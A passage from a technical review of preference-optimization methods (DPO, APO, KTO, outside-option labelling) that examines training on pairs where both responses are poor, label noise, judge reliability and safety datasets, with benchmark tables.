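$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l).$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely than under the reference model and the rejected response less likely. APO-down makes both less likely but reduces the rejected response's likelihood more, so it still uses the comparison.

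In APO-down, the strength of each push depends on the slope of $\sigma$, which is ¼ at zero and shrinks on either side. At the start of training, the first term pushes the chosen response down with a weight of ¼ and the second pushes it up with the same weight, so only the rejected response moves. Once the rejected response's implicit reward falls to −2, the upward push on the chosen response has shrunk to about 0.10 while the downward push is still 0.25, so the chosen response falls too.

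The rule for choosing a version is to use APO-zero if the chosen responses are better than what the policy writes and APO-down if they are worse, so the standard is relative to the policy. If a weak policy usually gives the July answer, under this rule it would learn the distance answer, even though both are wrong.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the rule by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four kinds of pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. Before training, the model scored 41.45 per cent on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in that score, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

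| Chosen and rejected responses | Chosen response compared with the policy's | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from other models | Usually worse | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Both from the policy | Slightly better | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision over the policy's original | Better | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the policy's | Better | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

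The rule worked for pairs from other models and for light revisions, and the same methods won in both cases on a later version of the benchmark. When both responses were poor, though, APO-down beat DPO by only 1.4 points, and scores varied by about a point between checkpoints. Choosing the wrong version of APO did far more harm, since APO-down lost 5.22 points on the light revisions.

When the policy wrote both responses, APO-down had the better average, but APO-zero had the better single checkpoint, with a gain of 4.65 points compared with 3.65 for APO-down. Following the rule was not enough when training on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, where SFT did better than either version of APO, possibly because those answers differed from the policy's in many irrelevant ways.

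D'Oosterlinck and colleagues picked one version for each dataset. A developer who has scores for individual responses could instead pick a version for each pair, which would suit a dataset where only some pairs are poor.

### Labels for single responses

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) removes the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Each training example is a single response with a label of desirable or undesirable, and training maximises its value:

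$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Relative to that model, the log-probability of a desirable response should rise by more than $z_0$, and that of an undesirable response should rise by less or fall. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the weights of desirable and undesirable examples.

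Under KTO a developer can label both answers about the seasons undesirable, and the policy will learn to avoid both. The training updates against each answer shrink as its implicit reward moves far from the reference point, so training does not keep lowering the probability of a response that has already become very unlikely. However, the comparison between the answers is lost, because two undesirable labels don't record that the July answer is worse.

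To use ordinary preference data with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues by default label every chosen response desirable and every rejected response undesirable, even when both are poor. They admit this is naive. If the data includes scores, they suggest labeling responses above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable. With a threshold of 5 out of 10, both answers about the seasons would be undesirable.

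The main KTO results label every chosen response as desirable and every rejected response as undesirable. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when trained with KTO and 40.0 per cent with DPO. It still scored 50.0 per cent when KTO used only one response from each pair. So labels for single responses can work as well as comparisons, at least for this model, but these results do not test a threshold that marks some chosen responses as undesirable.

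A dataset full of poor responses would also have far more undesirable examples than desirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues adjust for this by weighting the two kinds differently. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, they would set $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. With weights of this kind, a Llama model from 2023 could match DPO even with 90 per cent of its desirable examples removed. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to reduce factual errors in reasoning models, also cites KTO's tolerance of unequal labels as an advantage.

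D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that whether a response is desirable depends on the model. An answer that would improve a weak policy may be worse than what a strong one already produces. They tested a paired version of KTO that treats every chosen response as desirable. The MixEval-Hard score fell by 2.89 points on average with the data where chosen responses were usually worse than the policy's own. This is a good argument against labeling every chosen response as desirable. A threshold set at the policy's own level would avoid the problem, but a developer would have to raise it as the policy improved.

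### Letting the labeller reject both

A developer can also learn the standard from labellers by letting them turn down every response. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, borrow this idea from economics, where models of consumer choice include an outside option such as buying nothing. The labeller sees two responses and may pick either or neither. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward of a response and the outside option has a reward of 0, the probability of choosing response $i$ is

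$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}.$$

It follows that $R(x,y_i) = \log P(i) - \log P(\text{neither})$. A response with a positive reward is acceptable and one with a negative reward is not.

Suppose 100 people see the seasons pair, and 11 pick the distance answer, 9 pick the July answer and 80 pick neither. The rewards are then $\log(11/80) = -1.98$ and $\log(9/80) = -2.18$. If the counts for two correct explanations were 54, 44 and 2, the rewards would be 3.30 and 3.09. The gap is about 0.2 in both pairs, but the rewards are negative for the poor pair and positive for the good one. The outside option supplies the constant $c(x)$, which comparisons alone cannot determine.

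Its zero point depends on keeping all the rejections. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset let annotators indicate that neither response was valid, but its developers removed those pairs before training. Rho and Lee calculate how changing the share of rejections shifts the rewards. In the seasons example, discarding half of the "neither" choices would raise both rewards by $\log 2$, or 0.69, so a response just below the standard would appear acceptable.

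Their experiment is small. A model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier simulated the labellers. They used the reward model to pick the best of several samples, not to train the policy. On 1,000 prompts, the number of winning responses that the reward model wrongly accepted rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, because more samples gave it more chances to overrate a bad one. It accepted 54 per cent of the winners that were actually unacceptable. Splitting the samples into two batches and requiring a reward well above zero cut the wrong acceptances to 63.

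This supports asking labellers for an absolute standard, but it also shows that a learned standard is easy to overshoot. A policy trained to score above zero would presumably produce overrated responses too.

Even with a bounded scale, somebody has to label the point that counts as acceptable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed range of quality scores. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that its score is higher. Stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for every response leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine which scores are acceptable.

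### When declining to answer is better

When both responses in a pair are poor, declining to answer may be better than either. This matters most when nobody can supply a good answer, and that lack of good answers is also the strongest reason for training on the difference between poor responses.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built the choice between answering and abstaining into preference data. They asked four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, giving them ten passages from which to answer each question. In half of the cases, they removed the passage containing the answer, along with related passages. Another language model then labelled each response separately, starting with whether it attempted an answer or abstained.

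If the passages contained the answer, an attempt beat an abstention, and the judge ranked attempts by whether the passages supported them, then by correctness, then by completeness. If the answer was missing, an abstention beat any attempt, and two attempts tied even if one seemed much better. The researchers discarded ties and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

The same words can therefore be the best response or a failure, depending on whether the question is answerable. "I don't know" might be better than the distance answer to the seasons question, but a developer who always made it the chosen response would teach the policy to stop answering questions it could learn to answer. Franzone and colleagues avoid this by including cases in which abstaining loses.

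DPO on such pairs made reward models up to 25.6 percentage points more accurate than the starting model at identifying the better of two legal responses. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved by 16.2 points on questions about housing law in the United States. These gains do not show that a policy trained with the reward model would abstain at the right times. Differences in response length also caused problems because abstentions tend to be short, and the researchers got much better results after balancing the lengths.

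### Pairs in which both responses are unsafe

Safety training is a natural test for an absolute standard, because the less harmful of two answers to a dangerous request may still be one that no developer wants. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset with the labels such a standard needs. Annotators and a language model labelled each of its 265,000 responses safe or unsafe. Unsafe responses also have labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. For pairs, the dataset records separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful.

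Ji and colleagues use these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model's data includes the comparison and a sign for each response, +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The data can therefore rank one response as more harmful than another while still labeling both as harmful.

SafeDPO, a version of DPO for safety data, handles each pair according to whether its responses are labeled safe or unsafe. Cherednichenko and Klypa write that it swaps the preference labels if only the chosen response is unsafe, so that the safe response is preferred, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. SafeDPO also adds an offset to the loss. According to *BSO* (2026), this offset applies only when one response is safe and the other is not.

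Discarding these pairs is safer than training on them with plain DPO. Razin and colleagues trained their two models only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, so every chosen response complied with an unsafe request. Refusal rates fell about as much as with the full dataset. Lowering the probability of two compliant responses did not shift that probability to refusals, even though these models already refused most such requests. APO-down might have the same problem, because it controls the two responses in the pair but doesn't directly control what replaces them.

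However, the labels in SafeDPO only determine which pairs to train on and which response counts as chosen. The loss still depends on a difference between the two responses. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, SafeDPO lowered the probability of chosen responses and increased unnecessary refusals, much as DPO did.

A better solution is to find a safe response and put it in the pair. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes sampling several responses from the policy and scoring each for helpfulness and harm. The chosen response must be informative and clearly harmless, so a curt refusal ranks low even though it is safe. Two unsafe responses can then both serve as rejected responses. The method works only if the policy sometimes produces a safe and useful response, which is more likely for a harmful request than for a problem no model can solve.

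### Whether the standard stays the same

People find it harder to give absolute ratings than to state preferences, and comparisons were meant to avoid that difficulty. Ratings can also vary between annotators and from one prompt to the next, and if a threshold converts them into labels, a small difference can change the label.

PKU-SafeRLHF has this problem even with trained annotators. Ji and colleagues report that disagreements among annotators led to inconsistent harm labels. *CourtGuard* (2026), which judges safety against written policies, found that some of the dataset's labels flipped under a different set of rules. Most of these labels were for borderline responses that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. Both sets of labels may have been applied carefully, since the two sets of rules differ on which responses count as unsafe.

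The best reply is to ask for less precision. Ji and colleagues trained a model to detect harm and measured it by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 0.93 at separating unsafe responses from safe ones but only 0.49 at identifying minor harm. Part of the gap may reflect how rare each level is, but the result suggests that a yes-or-no standard is easier to learn than a fine scale. Franzone and colleagues also used broad labels. When they rebuilt their pairs from other judges' labels, 91.7 per cent kept the same preferred response and 1.2 per cent reversed. All the judges were language models, though, so they may share mistakes.

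An outside option accounts for some of the drift in standards between prompts. Rho and Lee let the standard vary by prompt, since a labeller may reject a small error in a factual answer but accept one in a story. Their model learns how each response compares with what labellers accept for that prompt, so an 8 for a poem need not mean the same as an 8 for a medical answer. Disagreement between labellers about the same prompt remains a problem, as does a standard that rises as models improve. A developer who keeps the original scores can move the threshold later as the standard rises, which is impossible if the dataset records only that a response was acceptable.

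Drift affects absolute labels most near the threshold. Raters who disagree about whether a plain but correct explanation of the seasons is good enough would probably still agree that the distance answer and the July answer are both wrong. An absolute label is therefore most reliable for clearly poor pairs, where a comparison alone is most likely to mislead. When both responses are close to the threshold, the comparison may be more reliable than the label.

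## Whether labels on poor, nearly tied pairs can be trusted

Training on the difference between two poor responses works only if the label is usually right about which is less bad. If the label on the seasons pair is close to random, a developer gains almost nothing by training on the pair instead of dropping it. An absolute label would still be useful, because rejecting both answers doesn't require anyone to rank them. So the four views differ partly over how often the labels on such pairs are right, which is a factual question.

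In the earlier example, a 55 per cent preference left a net weight of only 0.05 at the start of DPO training. The same calculation applies to wrong labels. If a label is right with probability $p$, the average push towards the better response is $p - \tfrac12$. Labels that are right 70 per cent of the time therefore give an average push of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for labels that are always right.

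### How many pairs are nearly tied

Most figures on preference data measure the gap between two responses, not whether either is good. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored responses out of 10, about half of the 61,000 pairs have a gap below 1 point, according to Pang and colleagues. The gap is below half a point in 7,387 pairs, or 12 per cent of the total. Guo and colleagues found that 12.1 per cent of pairs are exact ties in a version of UltraFeedback that developers often use for training. Because the two shares are so close, most of the pairs with a gap below half a point may be exact ties, for which the choice of "better" response is arbitrary.

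Small gaps are common in human labels too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and had to choose one even if both seemed equally good. Their choices averaged out to no preference in 22 per cent of pairs and a slight preference in another 33 per cent, leaving 45 per cent with a clear preference.

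These shares also depend on who does the labelling. In the successor dataset, one vendor's annotators most often called a response "better", while the most common result among another vendor's annotators was no overall preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspect in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the first vendor may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, although the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier.

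Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site that shows answers from two anonymous models side by side, can vote for a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1 per cent for almost evenly matched models, and fewer ties for less even matches. Guo and colleagues report a higher rate of 29.4 per cent for one release of Arena data, but that figure may include votes that both answers were bad. If it does, it reflects low quality as well as small differences between answers.

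### How many pairs are poor

Chatbot Arena also has a "both are bad" button, which gives a more direct count of poor pairs. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models that did not change during that time. On average, 17.1 per cent of the votes were "both are bad". The true share of poor pairs may be higher, because a visitor who dislikes both answers can still vote for the less bad one.

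*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a newer and much smaller arena that ran for four days at a 2026 research conference and online. Of its 1,291 valid votes, 129 (10 per cent) were "both are bad" and 159 (12 per cent) were ties. The models and voters were different, so the lower share of "both are bad" votes does not show that poor pairs have become rarer.

What counts as poor also changes over time. For unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs of models that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found the rise when they followed the same voters over time. Across all models on the site, however, the share rose only from 19.4 per cent in May 2023 to 20.6 per cent in August 2024, even though the later models were far better. Voters seem to have raised their standards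 about as fast as the models improved.

This makes an old "bad" label hard to compare with a new one, but a developer can correct for much of the drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the drift for each model from votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting that estimate cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Dataset developers often remove the poorest pairs before anyone trains on them. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Its guidelines reserve this option for egregious cases in which neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. In their example, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. An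 annotator could argue that 10 pm is less wrong because it is two hours closer, but a model seems unlikely to learn anything about time zones from that preference.

Under the same guidelines, the seasons pair would probably count as invalid, even though a model could learn something true about the hemispheres from its label. Fewer than 10 per cent of pairs had under three usable labels. Labels were missing either because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues excluded "neither" verdicts or because annotators skipped the task, so the figure does not show how many pairs were poor. HelpSteer3-Preference is stricter and removes a pair if even one annotator chose "neither". A developer who trains on either dataset will therefore see few pairs that are poor by a fixed standard, though many responses may still be worse than what a newer model writes.

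### What audits of open datasets found

*When Data is the Algorithm* checked the labels in five open datasets without paying people to redo them, by using a separate reward model to score both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of computer code, where mistakes are easier to spot. In HelpSteer2-Preference, one of the four, the score differences clustered more closely around zero than in the others.

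This does not mean that 20 to 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If the labels and the reward model are each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.75$$

of the pairs. If they share some errors, the labels could be less accurate than the agreement suggests.

One test of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of over 160,000 pairs, is how well reward models trained on it can tell a great response from a merely good one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which a seven-billion-parameter model trained on either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback scored below 55 per cent on this test, where guessing would score 50. A 70-billion-parameter model scored no higher than 60 per cent when trained on HH-RLHF, but over 80 per cent when trained on HelpSteer2.

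Shen, Sharma and Qin blame noisy labels for the low scores. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so label errors may not explain the whole difference. The test compares good responses with great ones, so it measures how well a model handles small gaps in quality, not how well it handles poor pairs. HH-RLHF probably also contains many pairs that are poor by current standards. Wang, Zeng and colleagues say its responses came from a few models that were already relatively weak by 2025.

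### How far people agree

People's labels become less consistent as the difference between the responses gets smaller. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so their comparisons can be checked against their ratings. When they called one response much better, the ratings differed by three or four points in 93.4 per cent of cases. When they called it slightly better, the most common difference was one point (58 per cent). Annotators still consistently favoured one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal ratings.

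Annotators at first agreed only moderately, scoring 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.878 after Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then removed pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference. Much of that rise comes from selecting labels that agreed, so the lower figure is a better guide to how far a developer can trust a label from one annotator.

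None of this measures agreement on poor pairs separately, and HelpSteer2's figures can't be used to measure it for the very worst pairs because they exclude the "neither" verdicts. The Arena votes offer an indirect test. As the share of "both are bad" votes rose, the share of votes for a winner fell and the share of ties did not change, so voters had started to reject both answers where they would previously have picked one.

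The stronger model's share of votes for a winner showed no trend in 2024. If those earlier choices had been coin tosses, its share should have risen as voters replaced them with "both are bad" votes. Suppose the stronger model wins 60 of 100 votes for a winner, and 20 of the 100 are coin tosses that split evenly. If those 20 become "both are bad" votes, the stronger model has 50 of the remaining 80, so its share rises from 60 to 62.5 per cent. The lack of a trend suggests that voters ranked the pairs they later rejected about as consistently as the pairs they went on accepting.

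This is encouraging for training on the difference, but it is inferred from totals. It covers answers close to what voters would accept, not the worst ones. It also counts a vote as right if it favours the model that is stronger overall, even though that model does not always give the better answer.

### Judges choosing between wrong answers

Before training a model on wrong answers only, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B rank the answers, then compared the rankings with their measures of wrongness, such as how much longer a path was than the shortest one. Accuracy averaged 55.3 per cent over all methods, only slightly better than guessing. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the best judge, and for two methods that need no judge.

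| Method | Pairs kept | Right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | Widest half of gaps in length | 48.8 |
| Prefer the answer that the model gave more often | Widest half of gaps in frequency | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o compares the two answers | All | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o compares them in both orders | Those with the same verdict both times | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o scores each answer | Widest half of gaps in score | 64.1 |
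| GPT-4o scores each answer | Widest tenth of gaps in score | 70.9 |

So the best result, 70.9 per cent, applies only to pairs that GPT-4o scored far apart. The seasons pair, with a gap of one point, is unlikely to be in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps. Judges often gave two wrong answers the same score even when one was clearly more wrong by Yao and colleagues' measures.

Keeping fewer pairs has a cost. If errors are random, the number of labels needed to show a given direction equally clearly is proportional to

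$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2},$$

which is 11.6 for an accuracy of 64.1 per cent and 4.7 for 70.9 per cent. Each label in the widest tenth is therefore worth about two and a half labels in the widest half, but there are only a fifth as many. A developer with a limited supply of pairs might do better to keep the larger set, unless wide gaps also teach more useful lessons.

GPT-4o was much worse at ranking its own wrong answers than those of other models. When only the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps were kept, its unweighted average accuracy over the four tasks was about 71 per cent on answers from the other two models and 52 per cent on its own. On one task, the three judges scored exactly 80, 20 and 40 per cent on GPT-4o's answers, which suggests that only a handful of pairs were left. Without that task, GPT-4o still averaged about 67 per cent on the other models' answers and only 56 per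 cent on its own. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, averaged 65 per cent on GPT-4o's answers over all four tasks, so those answers were not impossible to rank. Developers who have a model label its own responses may therefore get almost no training signal from pairs like these, since labels that are right 52 per cent of the time are barely better than chance.

Judges that were better at a task were generally also better at ranking wrong answers to it. Today's far stronger models should therefore rank wrong answers on these tasks better than GPT-4o did in 2024. But training on two poor responses is most justified when nobody can supply a good one, and even a strong judge may be unreliable on such problems.

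Newer judges also have trouble with close calls. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes judges comparing passages by their relevance to a search query. When the judges made a decisive choice, even the weakest was right more than 85 per cent of the time, and the best reached 93 per cent on one dataset. In other cases, a judge's preference changed when the order of the two passages was swapped. In about three quarters of these reversals, the judge was more than 95 per cent confident both times. The passages were not wrong answers, so these figures do not update those of Yao and colleagues. But they suggest that a developer should swap the order to find pairs the judge can't reliably tell apart, since its stated confidence won't reveal them.

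### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A tired annotator who clicks at random is equally likely to favour either response. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that careless votes often look just like arbitrary votes on responses that are hard to tell apart. Both kinds of vote add noise, but over many similar pairs the errors cancel, leaving a weaker training signal that still favours the better responses.

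A taste for long answers does not cancel. Suppose the distance answer has a reward 0.2 higher than the July answer, so that 55 per cent of labellers prefer it, and suppose labellers also add 0.5 to whichever answer is longer. The July answer is longer, so the distance answer's share becomes

$$\sigma(0.2 - 0.5) = \sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43.$$

Now 57 per cent prefer the July answer, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong result more certain. With a quality gap of 3, the same taste would lower the better response's share only from 95 to 92 per cent. Because a bias this small can reverse the majority preference on a nearly tied pair, near-ties deserve more suspicion than their random errors alone would justify.

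In Yao and colleagues' tests, the longer of two wrong answers was the less wrong one slightly less than half the time, so preferring longer answers would not have helped a judge choose between them. HelpSteer2's guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two responses are otherwise tied. This rule is deliberate, but it means some labels on near-ties teach a model only about length.

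A preference for the first or second position does less harm if developers shuffle the responses, because position is then unrelated to content. It still adds noise, mainly to close pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators chose the second response in 56 per cent of slight preferences but 52 per cent of stronger ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured whatever they read last. Favouring the last response read fits better with a bias that is larger in close pairs.

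Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combines the ratings of three LLM judges by taking the median. In one comparison, the median never beat the most accurate single judge and fell as much as 12.8 points short of it, although the researchers picked that judge using the same data, which gives it an advantage. In another, the median repeated 73 of 84 confident errors by a judge of a different type. Three judges that all favor length will agree on the longer answer, and their agreement can be mistaken for reliability.

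### How much label noise training can tolerate

Preference training can work even when many labels are wrong. Training on each of the four general datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm* improved the average scores of two models, even though a separate reward model disagreed with 20 to 30 per cent of the labels. Geng and colleagues got slightly better results by always preferring the larger model's response than by using GPT-4o's labels, although the two methods gave different labels for about a fifth of the pairs.

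In small tests by Yao and colleagues, more accurate labels were associated with answers that were slightly less wrong, but did not reliably produce more correct answers. The exception was biographies, where more accurate labels were associated with clear gains on both measures.

Removing suspect labels may still help. *When Data is the Algorithm* built a new dataset from the five it had audited, keeping only pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as the label. A Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for the best of the original datasets, and a Qwen model averaged 62.1 compared with 59.6. But the paper also selected for clear prompts, high-scoring responses and a useful mix of tasks, and found that no single filter was enough, so these gains don't measure the harm from wrong labels.

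Another option is to give doubtful labels less weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. This raised a reward model's score on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known winners, from 91.5 to 92.7 per cent. Adding the same numbers as margins, as Meta did for Llama 2, left the overall score at 91.5. Multiplying the loss makes slight preferences count for less without requiring any particular gap between the two responses' rewards.

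If a developer has an estimate of how often a type of label is right, the soft-label loss described earlier can use it directly. Setting the target probability to $p$ gives a target margin of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 0.89 for labels that are right 70.9 per cent of the time and 0.21 for those that are right 55.3 per cent of the time. This helps keep the policy from fitting random label errors too closely, but it doesn't correct a bias toward longer responses. An average accuracy of 70 per cent can include a group of nearly tied pairs in which the longer, worse response usually wins. To find that group, the developer has to check accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response is shorter.

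## Whether the better response's quality or the gap decides the result

Even with accurate labels, a developer has to decide which pairs to collect, and the published advice conflicts. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng and colleagues conclude that, once the chosen response is good enough, the quality gap between the two responses matters most. The findings of He and colleagues are closer to Pan's conclusion, because high-scoring chosen responses gave them better results than low-scoring ones.

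If the better response's quality decides the result, the developer should repair the seasons pair by replacing the distance answer with a correct explanation. If the gap decides it, the developer could keep the distance answer as the chosen response and pair it with something much worse than the July answer.

All three groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, so the conflict between their results has to come from differences in the pairs, the way each group measured quality, or the benchmarks.

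### Crossing quality with the gap

Pan and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback responses, combining high- or low-quality chosen responses with a large or small gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. They made two more by keeping a set of chosen responses and changing the rejected ones. A reward model scored the responses, and its scores have no fixed zero point. Each benchmark result is an average of three training runs.

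| Training pairs | Average chosen score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Same chosen responses as the row above, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 |
| Same chosen responses as the row above, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 |
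| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 |

With the gap roughly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap seems to have added 4.6 points at high quality and 3.0 at low quality, but the large-gap datasets also had better chosen responses, by 0.58 and 1.44 reward points respectively. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

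In the swapped datasets, improving the chosen responses also changes the AlpacaEval score roughly ten times as much as improving the rejected responses by about the same amount. Starting from the low-quality, small-gap pairs, replacing only the chosen responses with ones that score about three reward points higher raises the AlpacaEval score from 21.3 to 29.2. Then replacing the rejected responses with ones that also score about three points higher lowers it to 28.4.

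This is good evidence for improving chosen responses, but it doesn't show that poor pairs are useless. Training on the low-quality, small-gap pairs still raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, by 8.6 points. It didn't make the model's answers more accurate overall. The score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, fell by 2 points, while scores rose slightly on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The average of these three benchmarks was 71.1 before training and 71.0 after.

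### Twenty-one pairings of larger and smaller models

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by pairing each of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with every smaller one. This gave 21 datasets on the same prompts, and the larger model always wrote the chosen response. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

Tülu's average score on 11 benchmarks rose as the average gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Both that data and the delta learning recipe's best pairs had average gaps above 0.55, which may be why the two did about equally well.

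The 0.55 gap is an average over a dataset, so it isn't a suitable cut-off for individual pairs. For example, a dataset in which half the pairs are tied and the rest differ by 1.1 points has an average gap of 0.55. Label accuracy probably also rises with the gap, because the larger model should write the better response more often when the two models are further apart. Some of the early rise may therefore come from fewer wrong labels.

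To study how the quality of the chosen responses affects results, Geng and colleagues grouped the datasets by the model that wrote those responses and kept the best result in each group. Results improved little once that model was as good as Tülu. Keeping the best result favoured the strongest models, because the 72-billion-parameter model had six possible partners and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had only one. The levelling off is more convincing because the strongest models did only slightly better despite this advantage.

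SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it helped more as that model got stronger. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model did better than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues caution that Tülu had already gone through SFT on even stronger data, so further SFT may have had less to add.

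The exceptions are more relevant to poor pairs. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a smaller gain than their gap would predict. Geng and colleagues think this is because it was the only model used for chosen responses that was well below Tülu's level. So their results don't support ignoring the quality of a chosen response that is clearly worse than what the policy writes.

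Only the datasets that paired a chosen response from the 72-billion-parameter model with a rejected one from the 32-billion or 14-billion-parameter model left Tülu worse than before, so a very good chosen response doesn't guarantee an improvement. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, a case of likelihood displacement, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. They leave open what makes a gap useful besides its size.

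### A test with no gap at all

Pang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of absolute quality by removing the quality gap within each pair. They selected 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score, then trained two models on each set with DPO. The table shows the models' AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model | Before preference training | High-scoring ties | Low-scoring ties |
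|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73 | 2.68 | 2.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.39 | 4.20 | 3.27 |

They conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than that of the gap. Their results hardly support even that. Llama did slightly better with the low-scoring ties, while Mistral did better with the high-scoring ones by only 0.93 points, and the standard error of a single score in the main Mistral runs was between about 0.4 and 0.9 points. A run on 2,000 pairs also makes only about 16 updates at their usual batch size of 128.

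Collecting more pairs with no scored difference would not show whether the better response's quality or the gap decides the result. Over many true ties, the labels don't consistently train the model towards better responses, whether the responses in the pairs are excellent or terrible. Any remaining effect could come from a difference the scores didn't measure, such as length.

The question is whether a model learns more from a preference for a response rated 9 over one rated 7 than from a preference for a 3 over a 1. To test this, researchers have to raise or lower the quality of both responses together while keeping a real gap between them, as Pan et al. and He et al. did.

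### A formula that allows a policy to surpass its data

Pan and colleagues also argue from theory that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well DPO can perform. They derive a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, but the formula supports this limit less strongly than they suggest.

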